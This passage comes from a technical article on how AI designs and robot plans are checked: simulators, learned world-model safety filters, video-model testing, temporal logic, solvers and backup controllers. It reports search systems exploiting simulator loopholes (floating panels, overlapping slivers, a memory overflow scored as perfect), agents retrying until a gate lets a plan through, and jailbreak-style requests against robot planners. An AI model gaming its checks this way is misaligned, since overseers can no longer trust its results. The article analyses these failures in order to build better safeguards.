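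The first search found structures about four times as good as a flat panel, but their panels floated unsupported in the air, which let light pass underneath. The simulator calculated light and shadow but not gravity, so it did not penalize these designs. The search also tried moving panels outside the permitted space, where nothing would shade them.

A coding agent called Antigravity, working with a human expert, identified the floating panels and wrote a patch. The patch adds a test that starts from the panels touching the ground and follows shared corners from panel to panel. If the test cannot reach every panel, the design gets a heavy penalty.

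The search then found another way to score well. It produced slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. The ray tracer failed to register solid surfaces separated by such tiny gaps, so light went through one panel as if it were not there and the panel below collected it again. This is much like the steel ball that passes through the metal sheet. The team added penalties for overlaps, and later searches gave structures without these faults:

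| Structure | Panel area, compared with a flat panel | Energy in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 mWh |
| New table-shaped design | 3 | 2,012 mWh |
| Open cube, designed by people in 2012 | 5 | 2,265 mWh |
| New design with an open south side | 5 | 2,331 mWh |
| New waffle-shaped design | Up to 20 | 2,314 mWh |

With the loopholes closed, the best design produced 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel, but only 2.9% more than the human design with the same panel area. The table-shaped design may be more useful, because it produces 89% of the cube's energy with 40% less panel area.

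The patches cover only the loopholes that somebody noticed. The test for floating panels checks whether panels share corners but not whether the joints could carry the weight, so a large roof hanging from one corner would pass. The earlier exploits were easy to suspect because they gave enormous scores and looked absurd. A simulator flaw that raised scores by 3% would be much harder to notice and would be enough to explain the whole lead over the cube, and nobody has built the new structures to check whether that lead is real.

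### A long record of similar cases

This behaviour is much older than language models. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, 16 of which had not been documented before. In some, a system met the stated objective without doing the intended task. In others, it broke a constraint its developers thought was secure. Dharna and colleagues argue that language models have not removed these problems and can make them worse.

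Their collection is a sequel to one that Lehman and colleagues published in 2020, about programs that improve designs by imitating evolution. In one case from the 1990s, such a program had to find a gentle way to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. It found solutions that used an extremely large force, which overflowed the simulator's memory and counted as zero, so the most violent landings received a perfect score. The Therac-25's radiation sensors failed in much the same way when they saturated.

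People remember and report surprising cases, so we can't tell from either collection how often this happens. But together they are good evidence that the floating panels weren't a fluke of one system.

Ordinary engineering software can also improve the measure it is given much more than it improves the design. Starostina and colleagues also ran Tosca, a commercial program that reshapes parts to reduce stress, on the original stent. The stress it was set to reduce fell by 39%, but strain built up in small areas next to the reshaped ones. Tosca was set to leave those small areas unchanged, and they did not count towards its target. The stent's actual score improved by only 10% and then got worse again. Tosca did better from a different starting design, and an expert might have set it up differently.

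### The best of a thousand

A checker's errors can mislead even if the checker has no loopholes. An agent that generates many candidates and submits the one with the best score tends to pick a design that the checker has overrated.

Suppose an agent designs 1,000 versions of a part. Their true peak stresses follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 MPa and a standard deviation of 10 MPa. The solver's errors also follow a bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 MPa, and are independent of the true stresses. The reported stress is the true stress plus the error, so its standard deviation is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 MPa.

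The lowest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The winner's reported stress is therefore about 200 − 3.24 × 14.1 = 154 MPa, or 46 MPa below average. Quality and error have the same spread, so each contributes half of that difference on average, and the winner's true stress is about 177 MPa.

If the limit is 165 MPa, the winner passes the check easily but typically exceeds the limit by 12 MPa in reality. In about four out of five such batches, none of the 1,000 parts would actually meet the limit.

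| Candidates | Winner's reported stress | Winner's true stress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 MPa | 200 MPa | 0 MPa |
| 10 | 178 MPa | 189 MPa | 11 MPa |
| 100 | 165 MPa | 182 MPa | 18 MPa |
| 1,000 | 154 MPa | 177 MPa | 23 MPa |

A longer search still finds better parts, but the solver's report becomes less reliable. A more accurate solver helps a lot. If the spread of its errors were a third of the spread in true quality, error would account for only a tenth of the winner's advantage, because the two shares are proportional to the squares of the spreads (1 to 9).

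Real errors are often less regular than this. A loophole may affect only a few designs but add a huge amount to their scores, so the winning design's advantage can be almost entirely error, as it was with the floating panels.

The best remedy is to retest the winner with a method that does not share the first checker's errors. Running the same solver on the same file repeats them. Building a new mesh, as the stent team did, reveals mesh errors but not a missing physical effect such as crimping. The fuller stent model was a much better test. Some of the drop from 25% to 14% may come from this selection effect, but the alloy and the loading also changed, so one design is not enough to tell how much.

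The same arithmetic applies to an agent that keeps trying until a gate lets it through. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of bad proposals. If an agent submits 20 different bad ones and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Revised versions of one plan usually have related errors, so the real figure could be quite different. Still, anyone who relies on an approval should know how many attempts the agent made to get it.

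## Learned world models as checkers

Lifting an open bag of sweets is hard to simulate because the simulator needs equations for how the bag folds in the gripper and how the sweets slide around inside it. A learned world model learns to predict the result from recordings of earlier actions, so nobody has to write those equations. This also makes it attractive for liquids, cloth and clutter. However, its predictions can be badly wrong in situations unlike the recordings, and a wrong prediction can look as convincing as a right one.

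### From a camera image to a verdict

A typical checker of this kind works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera image into a list of numbers that represents the scene, called the latent state.
2. A predictor takes the latent state and a proposed action, and calculates the next latent state.
3. The predictor repeats this with its own output and the next action until it reaches the end of the plan or a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.
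4. A second network, trained on examples of success and failure, scores the predicted states.

A checker that reacted only to a visible spill would be too late. If a robot yanks the closed end of an open bag upwards, the sweets may still be inside for a moment, but no later movement can keep them there. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore adds a network that estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure. The network gives each state a value, which is the lower of the state's own score and the value of the best state the robot can reach next. A negative value means failure is unavoidable.

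Suppose the scores for the bag are as follows:

| State of the bag | Score | Best the robot can do next | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | Keep it level | 1 |
| Just yanked upwards | 0.2 | Nothing prevents a spill | −1 |
| Spilled | −1 | The sweets stay on the table | −1 |

The yanked bag has a positive score because nothing has spilled yet, but its value is already −1. In one of the team's simulations, a robot knocked over two blocks while reaching for a third. The value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

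A safety filter uses these values while the robot works. Before each action, it predicts the next state and allows the action if that state's value is above a small margin. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that should keep the robot furthest from failure. The check and the substitute action depend on the same world model, so one error in the model can make both wrong.

### How errors add up

When the predictor uses its own output as input, errors carry over into later steps. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 50-step prediction has only about a 60% chance of being right throughout (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

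| Accuracy of each step | 4 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 77.8% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 27.7% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

Real errors are rarely independent, and most are matters of degree. Suppose each step adds a 1 mm error to an object's predicted position. After 50 steps, the prediction is 50 mm off if the errors all point the same way, but typically only about 7 mm off (√50) if each is forwards or backwards at random. In some scenes, errors also shrink over time. For example, a ball dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom.

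The usual remedy is to limit how many steps the model predicts in a row. In one experiment, Nakamura and colleagues limited the predictions they used for training to 25 steps. During operation, their filter predicts one step, then starts again from a new camera image. The value accounts for the more distant future, but the network that estimates it learned from the world model's predictions, so errors in those predictions can still affect the value.

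### Video or a compact state

Some world models produce video of what the cameras would show. A person can watch the video, and a robot's ordinary control software can run inside the model because that software takes camera images as input. But generating video takes a lot of computing, much of it used for details such as the grain of the table.

Other models predict only the latent state, which is usually much faster, but the encoder may leave out something important. For example, a robot knows its own position from its sensors, while an obstacle appears only in the camera image. If the encoder drops the obstacle, the safety filter can't react to it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes this problem and compares filters that use the planner's latent state with one that has a separate latent state for safety. The separate latent state kept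 the obstacle, and at one calibrated setting its filter refused about half as many safe actions as the others did.

Compact models can also be too slow. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that accepts safety rules in ordinary language. One version took more than four times the 50 milliseconds available for each action. In the experiments the simulator paused while the filter ran, but a real robot would have to use a faster version.

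### Four blocks and three candidate plans

In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) describe a checker for whole plans. They tested it on a low-cost robot arm that could put each of four coloured blocks in a bin, on another block or beside one. GPT-4o proposed three plans for each request. A world model predicted the latent state after each movement, and a second network, the critic, scored the predictions by checking for incoherent changes between steps and estimating whether the final state met the goal. Each step covered a complete pick-and-place movement, so the system never had to predict more than four steps ahead.

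In one case, the user asked for the red block to go to the left of the blue one. GPT-4o's first plan moved the red block, but the world model did not predict that the block would end up there. The second plan passed, and the robot carried it out.

If the critic rejected every plan, GPT-4o could try again up to twice. If no plan passed after that, the robot executed the best one anyway. Verify2Act therefore doesn't reliably block rejected plans, but it could if the robot stopped after the last failed retry.

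Eze and Crick compared it with GPT-4o alone and with two other world models. RLA-WM also predicts a compact state, while the diffusion model generates pictures of the expected result. Each method had 60 attempts, ten at each of six tasks:

| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Plans that were correct | Attempts that failed despite a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify2Act | 83.3% | 100% | 16.7% |
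| RLA-WM | 61.7% | 95.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 53.3% | 93.3% | 43.3% |
| Diffusion model | 46.7% | 93.3% | 46.7% |

(The published outcomes for GPT-4o alone add up to 103%, so at least one of those figures must be slightly wrong.)

Verify2Act succeeded in 18 more of its 60 attempts than GPT-4o did, but most of that lead came from having fewer failures in execution. GPT-4o's plan was wrong in only 4 attempts, so correcting every plan could have added at most 4 successes. All ten of Verify2Act's own failures happened because the arm slipped while grasping or placing a block. All the methods used the same movement skills, so the plans Verify2Act chose may have been easier to carry out, or the arm may have happened to slip less often. The 30-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the checker detects bad plans.

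In a separate, more direct test, Eze and Crick had each world model rank the possible plans for 42 real scenes. Verify2Act put a correct plan first in 97.6% of the scenes and RLA-WM in 71.4%, compared with about 6% for random guessing. For these results, other software first located the blocks and gave the models a clean computer-generated picture. With the original camera images, the figures fell to 71.4% for Verify2Act and 23.8% for RLA-WM.

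The answer key for this test came from an ordinary simulator that started from the measured positions of the blocks, so that simulator could presumably have ranked the plans itself. A learned model is more useful where no good simulator exists, but this test did not cover such a case.

The critic's verdicts with RLA-WM were close to useless. About 38% of plans never passed the critic, but the robot carried them out anyway. These plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the plans that passed, so a strict gate would have blocked the more successful group.

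Verify2Act raised the success rate from 17% with GPT-4o alone to 58% in a harder simulated task, assembling nuts in a cluttered scene. But when its critic accepted a plan, the plan succeeded only 61.8% of the time, compared with 78.9% for the diffusion model. The diffusion model took 5.1 seconds to predict a plan's outcome, while Verify2Act's world model took 0.08.

### A bag of Skittles

Nakamura and colleagues provide better evidence on materials that are hard to simulate. Their filter had to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 short runs. In 1,000 the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag safely, and in 150 it spilled sweets. People labelled the images that showed a spill, so nobody had to describe a spill in equations.

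The team then trained a controller that tended to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled at least one Skittle in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. A better controller spilled one Skittle in one of 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. With one of these bags, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late. The encoder probably represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the predictor had not been trained on how they bend.

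The recordings have to include failures, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict. Spilling 150 bags of sweets to record failures is harmless, but few laboratories would break 150 flasks of acid to train a checker. The filter also needs retraining for each new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a way to add new kinds without retraining, by letting the user supply an image of the situation to avoid while the robot is running.

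### Confident mistakes

A world model still makes predictions when it has no relevant data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car. The training data contained no recordings of the car inside a forbidden area. When the predicted path entered that area, the model's next image showed that the car had jumped to a safe location. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in. A filter that searches for the safest action can even favour such errors, just as choosing the top-scoring of a thousand designs favours designs whose scores are too high.

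Their remedy is to train several predictors on the same data with different starting values. The predictors tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in unfamiliar ones, so the filter treats strong disagreement as a danger in itself. In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling it:

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
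| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Earlier filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter that avoids unfamiliar predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |

On a real robot playing Jenga, the new filter also prevented more collapses than the earlier one when the team replayed 50 runs that had brought the tower down.

Seo and colleagues set the filter's disagreement threshold using a separate set of ordinary recordings, so that familiar movements rarely exceed it. This method provides a statistical guarantee that limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not the number of unfamiliar dangers the filter will miss.

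Predictors can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car driving over a slippery patch that made it go 1.5 times as fast. None of the predictors had been trained on recordings with such a patch. Their predictions still agreed, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal's filter compares each prediction with the next camera image. It evaluates a range of possible states around each new prediction and uses the lowest value among them, widening the range if recent predictions have been wrong. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4 and the filter intervenes below 0.15. After accurate predictions, the lowest value nearby might be 0.35, so the robot continues. After large errors, the wider range includes a state with a value of −0.1, so the filter intervenes.

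The filter was tested on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The test replayed throws that had originally succeeded or missed, with different filters in place, for a total of 480 runs. When the camera images arrived late, this filter prevented twice as many misses as the best alternative. It needed about 40 milliseconds per step, which was fast enough for that robot. It starts out cautiously but can adapt only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late if the first wrong prediction causes the robot to drop a flask.

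A filter can also be too cautious. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model in a simulated robot-arm task, the filter from Seo and colleagues had the lowest failure rate but often left the robot stuck.

### Testing robots inside generated video

Google DeepMind has used a video model to look for dangerous behaviour before a robot meets the situation in the real world. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes training the video generator Veo 2 further on robot recordings, then using it to predict what four cameras would show as a two-armed robot moved. The robot's controller, a network that turns images and instructions into movements, received these generated images in place of real camera images.

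The team compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the controller and five tasks. Veo ranked the versions accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. It also predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would hurt performance most, followed by a new background and then extra toys on the table. The real trials gave a similar order.

To look for safety problems, the team edited hazards into pictures of the workspace. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still in the way. The team then set up similar scenes with real props, and the physical robot did the same things. These examples show that the method can find real dangers without putting anyone at risk. The team did not report how many predicted dangers were false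 or how many real ones Veo missed, so readers cannot calculate a false accept rate from the examples.

A good ranking is enough to choose between two controllers, but a gate has to judge a single movement. The predictions also covered only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere during contact. The Gemini team argues that video models are still promising because conventional simulators are hard to tune for liquids and soft objects.

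### Falling balls and melting ice

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measured whether video models obey physical laws. Neither included DeepMind's version of Veo, so the results don't directly apply to it.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 40 tasks and measured the objects in 1,280 generated videos to check, for example, whether the distance a ball falls grows with the square of the time. The best model, Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76 out of 100. All eight scored between 93 and 99 at showing water settle to the same level in connected vessels. None earned any physics points on the task of showing a block of ice melt with a stone inside.

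A smooth video is weak evidence of correct physics. Every free-fall clip passed the test for consistent objects and continuous motion, but the average score was 26.61, and up to 15 of those points came from that test.

The measurements also have weaknesses. The automatic scores agreed with a person's ranking of two videos in 52% of cases, and people agreed with one another in only 57%. *PVBench* (2026), another benchmark from October, describes the physical plausibility of generated video as "poorly measured".

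In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models respond to stated physical conditions. They specified the gravity, friction or starting speed in the prompt, then used a simulator to find the value that best matched the generated motion. MiniMax-H3 had the lowest gravity error, 73.5%, while the same method gave an error of 3.6% on physically correct videos. When prompted for the Moon's gravity, 1.62 m/s², MiniMax-H3 produced motion that matched 11.8 m/s². Under that gravity, a ball would fall two metres in about 0.6 seconds instead of 1.6.

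The study also used pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. In one pair, a fast book tips a can onto a shelf, but a slower one leaves it on the table. When the prompts described the expected outcome, the best model got both outcomes right in 42% of the pairs that could be judged. Without that description, no model exceeded 12%. A checker also has to distinguish safe actions from similar unsafe ones, and nobody can tell it the outcome in advance.

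### Laws or nearby examples

Researchers still dispute whether these models learn physical laws or imitate the closest examples in their training data. Either way, the predictions can be the same in familiar situations. A model that had learned how gravity works should correctly show objects falling on the Moon, whereas one that imitates would tend to show them falling much as they do on Earth, where most videos are filmed. MiniMax-H3's result fits imitation better, although the model may have ignored the number in the prompt.

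The results of the robot experiments are mixed. The Skittles filter worked with new colours but not with stiffer bags, so it had learned more than the look of one bag but not how bags in general behave. Nakamura and colleagues trained another model on a simulated car that only went straight or turned left, and the resulting filter classified positions as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. This gap in the data caused false rejects, whereas the car that seemed to teleport would have caused a false accept.

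Extra training can help. PhysResponse trained one model on simulated videos of 16 kinds of interaction and tested it on four others. On the new kinds, its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%, and its speed error from 93% to between 13% and 16%. Copying whole scenes would not easily explain this improvement. But the new interactions used the same objects and the same ranges of gravity, friction and speed as the training videos, so the model may have recombined elements it had already seen. A stronger test would leave weak gravity out of the training videos and then have the model generate scenes set on the Moon.

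## Formal verification as a checker

Formal verification proves that no possible run can break a rule such as "the robot never runs into the wall", as long as the robot and its surroundings behave as a written model describes. A simulator computes only one run at a time, so a robot may stop in front of a wall in 10,000 simulated runs and still hit it in the next, when it starts from a speed or distance that nobody tried.

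### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s. Its brakes take effect 0.1 seconds after the command, and then slow it by 2 m/s². The robot covers 0.1 m before the brakes take effect. Braking from speed v at a rate a takes a distance of v² ÷ (2a), which is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 m here. The robot therefore has to send the brake command at least 0.35 m from the wall.

This calculation covers a single speed. A proof for all speeds needs an invariant, a condition that stays true once it is true. For this robot, the invariant is that the distance to the wall is at least the braking distance, v² ÷ 4. The proof is short:

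1. While the robot brakes, the distance to the wall shrinks by v metres per second.
2. The braking distance shrinks at the same rate, because its rate of change is (v ÷ 2) × 2 = v.
3. The difference between the two stays constant, so a robot that had enough room when the brakes took hold has enough room until it stops.

Stronger brakes only increase the difference. The controller then only has to give the brake command early enough for the condition to hold when the brakes take effect. This short argument covers infinitely many runs, and a program can check each of its steps.

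### The same robot on a wet floor

Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes can slow the robot by only 1 m/s². The robot still gives the brake command 0.35 m from the wall and has 0.25 m left when the brakes take hold. Over that distance, v² falls by 2 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.5, from 1 to 0.5, so the robot hits the wall at √0.5, or about 0.7 m/s. This happens even though the proof is valid, because the proof assumed stronger braking than the wet floor allows.

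The designer can assume weaker brakes, at a price:

| Braking assumed in the proof | Robot begins to stop at | Dry floor (2 m/s²) | Wet floor (1 m/s²) | Oily floor (0.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 0.35 m | Stops at the wall | Hits it at 0.71 m/s | Hits it at 0.87 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 0.60 m | Stops 0.25 m short | Stops at the wall | Hits it at 0.71 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.10 m | Stops 0.75 m short | Stops 0.50 m short | Stops at the wall |

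The most cautious robot is safe on all three floors, but on a dry floor it would always stop far too early when approaching a bench at full speed. In a small laboratory it would spend most of its time moving very slowly.

Another option is to test the assumption while the robot is working. Waiting until the robot has to brake is too late, because by the time it has measured a deceleration of 1 m/s², it needs 0.5 m to stop and has at most 0.25 m. A short brake test in the middle of the room would reveal the problem in time, unless the floor is wet only near the wall.

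### Barrier functions

A barrier function is a formula that is positive while the machine is safe and reaches zero at the edge of danger. A filter then limits how fast the value may fall, and the limit gets stricter as the value approaches zero. For a robot that can set its own speed, the simplest barrier function is the distance to the wall. Suppose the filter lets the robot approach at no more than twice the remaining distance per second:

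| Distance to the wall | Highest speed allowed | A command of 1 m/s becomes | A command of 0.4 m/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

The filter picks the permitted command closest to the agent's. If the robot is heading for the wall at an angle, the filter reduces its speed towards the wall but not along it. This makes barrier functions less disruptive than a gate that can only approve or reject commands.

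The robot must also be physically able to stay within the limit. To follow this rule from 1 m/s, it must brake at 2 m/s² at first and more gently afterwards. The brakes can barely achieve this on a dry floor, and only if they act without delay. They can't achieve it on a wet floor, so the filter's guarantee fails there, just as the other proof did.

A barrier function is easy to find for a robot and a wall, but very hard to find for a six-jointed arm that carries a flask past a person. One approach is to train a neural network to act as the barrier function. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme that she directs, that checking such a function is far easier than finding it. An AI system can therefore do the search without having to be trusted, because a small, trusted program checks the result and returns a counterexample if the function fails.

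### Reachability

Reachability analysis looks for the point of no return. It starts from the harm and works backwards to every state from which no command can prevent it. For the robot with brakes of 2 m/s², ready to act at once, these are the states in which the distance to the wall is less than v² ÷ 4:

| Speed | Collision is unavoidable within |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.06 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.25 m |
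| 2 m/s | 1 m |

At 2 m/s and 0.9 m from the wall, the robot hasn't hit anything yet but will certainly crash. Here a program can use equations to compute the boundary between states like this one and states where the robot can still avoid a crash. The filter that protected the bag of Skittles estimated the same kind of boundary with neural networks.

For more complicated machines, the program divides the possible states into a grid. It marks every state that counts as a crash, then repeatedly marks states from which every command leads to a marked one, until it finds no more. With 100 values each for position and speed, the robot has 10,000 states. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, which gives 100¹², or 10²⁴ states, too many for any computer. Engineers therefore approximate the dangerous region and make sure that any error can only make it too large.

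Such approximations can be too loose to be useful. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives an example in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post about possible projects. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a basic method that tracks only ranges treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a correct but nearly useless answer of between −1 and 1. A checker with bounds this loose might calculate that an arm could be anywhere on the bench and reject every movement. Splitting the range into 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 narrows the answer to between −0.5 and 0.5, but every split adds computation.

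### Temporal logic

Many rules in homes and laboratories concern the order of events more than distances or speeds. Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for computer programs in 1977, expresses such rules with a few operators, including "always", "eventually" and "until":

| Rule | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| Never put the book in the mailbox | Always not (book in mailbox) |
| After going to the lamp, visit the television | Always (if at lamp, then eventually at television) |
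| Don't pick up the pie before the fish is in the fridge | Not (holding pie) until (fish in fridge) |

Software can turn each formula into a small state machine and use it to check a plan step by step. The machine for the pie rule starts in a waiting state, and picking up the pie in that state breaks the rule. Once the fish is in the fridge, the rule no longer restricts anything. No single action breaks a rule with "eventually", so the checker has to reject any attempt to finish before the robot has visited the television.

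The examples come from Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, an early attempt to enforce such rules on a robot with a language model. People wrote the rules in English, GPT-4 translated them into temporal logic, and experts checked the translations. A monitor then blocked any action that would break a rule, and the planner received an explanation and chose again. These are the results for simulated household tasks with one to five rules:

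| | Tasks completed | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 94% | 30% |
| Rules only in the prompt | 100% | 56% |
| Monitor, translations not checked | 88% | 94% |
| Monitor, translations checked by experts | 98% | 100% |

The 100% is close to what the design guarantees, because the simulator gave the monitor the true state of every object. The third row is more informative because the logic was just as strict, but mistranslated rules let some violations through and prevented some tasks from being completed.

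Mistranslations can be subtle. The standard form of "until" requires the second event to happen at some point, so a robot that touches neither the pie nor the fish breaks the pie rule in the table, even though it obeys the English sentence. A weaker form of "until" avoids this, and Yang and colleagues use it for a similar rule in their longer example.

The monitor also prevented every violation in tests on a real four-legged robot with up to ten rules per task. A planner with the rules only in its prompt broke at least one rule in every run with more than five rules. For this test, Yang and colleagues assumed that the translations were right and that nothing mechanical would fail. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer models probably follow long lists of rules better.

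### Rules written by a language model

Few laboratories have an expert in temporal logic, and rules written in advance may not cover a room that the robot has just entered. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write rules for the robot's current surroundings. Its system, RoboGuard, starts with general instructions such as "do not physically harm anyone". GPT-4o combines these with the robot's current map to produce specific rules in temporal logic. If the map shows a person, for example, it might write "never go to person 1". Software then checks the robot's plan against the rules and replaces a plan that breaks them.

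The tests mostly used requests designed to trick the robot's planner into harmful behaviour. In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of these requests that led to unsafe plans from 92.3% to 2.3%. The share rose to 5.2% when the attacker could see the map and RoboGuard's internal rules. The robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped every harmful plan in a smaller set of tests.

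Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always obeys the rules, whatever plan the robot proposed. The guarantee depends on those rules, which a language model wrote. When they stopped GPT-4o from reasoning step by step before it wrote the rules, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4.3% to 12.8% in one set of tests, even though the proof still held. In one example, GPT-4o left out the rule about a person, which could cause a false accept. It also banned the robot from entering a doorway when the robot only needed to avoid stopping there, which could cause a false reject.

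The check depends just as much on the map. In one test, the user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so no rule mentioned a person, and RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot's sensors detected someone, the person appeared on the map, GPT-4o wrote a rule covering them, and RoboGuard blocked the collision. If the sensors had missed the person, the plan would have passed every check. A rule about destinations also doesn't cover how the robot moves, so the robot could obey "never go to person 1" and still hit them while passing.

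### Verified plans that failed on a real arm

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, tested what happens after a plan has passed. They trained small language models to plan for robots, with a formal verifier to score the plans. Like RABIT, the verifier describes each action by its conditions and effects. It runs four checks in order:

1. The plan must be readable and use only known actions and objects.
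2. Every action must be possible when its turn comes.
3. The plan must obey the safety rules, such as "tighten nut 1 before nut 2".
4. It must reach the goal.

On 200 test problems, 70.5% to 76% of the trained models' plans passed all four checks, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31% for Claude Sonnet 5. The comparison disadvantages the large models, which had no special training and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Most of their rejected plans contained an impossible action. Hardly any were counted as safety violations, but the verifier records only the first fault in each plan, so they may also contain safety violations that it didn't record.

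The team then had two versions of the smallest model plan block-stacking tasks for a real desktop arm. Only plans that passed the verifier reached the arm:

| | Earlier version | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 30 |
| Plans accepted | 17 | 19 |
| Accepted plans that worked | 13 | 14 |
| Accepted plans that failed | 4 | 5 |

Nine of the 36 accepted plans failed, either because the arm placed a block too inaccurately or because the stack grew beyond the arm's reach. These failures do not contradict the verifier's proof, which covered the order of the actions and assumed that "put block A on block B" always works.

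The two causes need different remedies. A height limit would be easy to add to the model, and the verifier would then reject stacks that are too tall. Inaccurate placement is partly random, so a yes-or-no description of each action cannot capture it. The model would need probabilities, or a camera would have to check each block after the arm puts it down.

The verifier also relied on a model that translated photographs of the blocks into the formal notation. If that model mistook one block for another, the proof would apply to a pile that differed from the real one.

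### Constraint solvers

A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and searches for values that satisfy all of them. To check a rule, an engineer has the solver search for a case that breaks it. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the rule holds for every case the conditions allow.

For the robot and the wall, the conditions could be a speed of up to 1 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking of 1 to 2 m/s². The engineer asks the solver for a case in which the robot needs more than 0.35 m to stop. The solver can return a speed of 1 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², which needs 0.6 m. This is the wet-floor case, and the solver finds it even if nobody considered water, but only because the engineer allowed for weak braking. If the braking range starts at 2 m/s², the solver correctly reports that no such case exists.

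Solvers are especially useful for designs with adjustable dimensions. Suppose a plate can be 25 to 60 mm wide, with a central hole of 8 to 20 mm, and at least 5 mm of metal must remain on each side of the hole. A 40 mm plate with a 10 mm hole has 15 mm on each side, but a solver would find that a 25 mm plate with a 20 mm hole has only 2.5 mm. A finite element analysis of the 40 mm plate could not reveal this, because it tests one set of dimensions at a time.

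Singh and Dubey's *CADEngBench* uses a solver called Z3 in this way. The benchmark has 40 mechanical design tasks and four levels of checks. The program that a model writes must produce a valid solid with the right shape, and the design must remain valid when its dimensions change and satisfy physical formulas like the one for the steel bracket. Z3 is used in the level that checks changing dimensions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of five models, passed all four levels on 22 tasks. CADCoder, a model that specialises in design programs, produced a valid solid in 39 tasks but passed the level with Z3 in only 2. That level also includes a test that tries altered dimensions, so the score doesn't show how many faults Z3 found.

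With many variables or complicated equations, a solver may run out of time before it finds a violating case or proves that none exists. A gate has to treat a timeout as a rejection, because otherwise it would pass designs that the solver couldn't verify.

### A backup controller

Nobody can prove much about a language model with billions of parameters. One solution, called a Simplex architecture, is to pair the unverified agent with a simpler backup controller that engineers can verify. A monitor leaves the agent in control while the backup could still bring the system to safety, and switches to the backup just before it no longer could.

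For the robot and the wall, the backup does nothing except brake. Suppose the monitor decides every 0.1 seconds, and the agent wants to keep driving at 1 m/s:

| Distance now | Distance after one more step | Could the backup still stop the robot? | Who controls the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 m | 0.50 m | Yes, it needs 0.35 m | Agent |
| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | Yes | Agent |
| 0.40 m | 0.30 m | No | Backup |

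The backup takes over at 0.40 m, and the robot stops 5 cm from the wall. The proof covers the brakes and the monitor, so it would remain valid if somebody replaced the agent with a newer model. The monitor also needs to check only the next step or two, which is much easier than proving that the agent's whole plan is safe. The check for an arm that works beside a person likewise allows a movement only if the arm could still stop in time.

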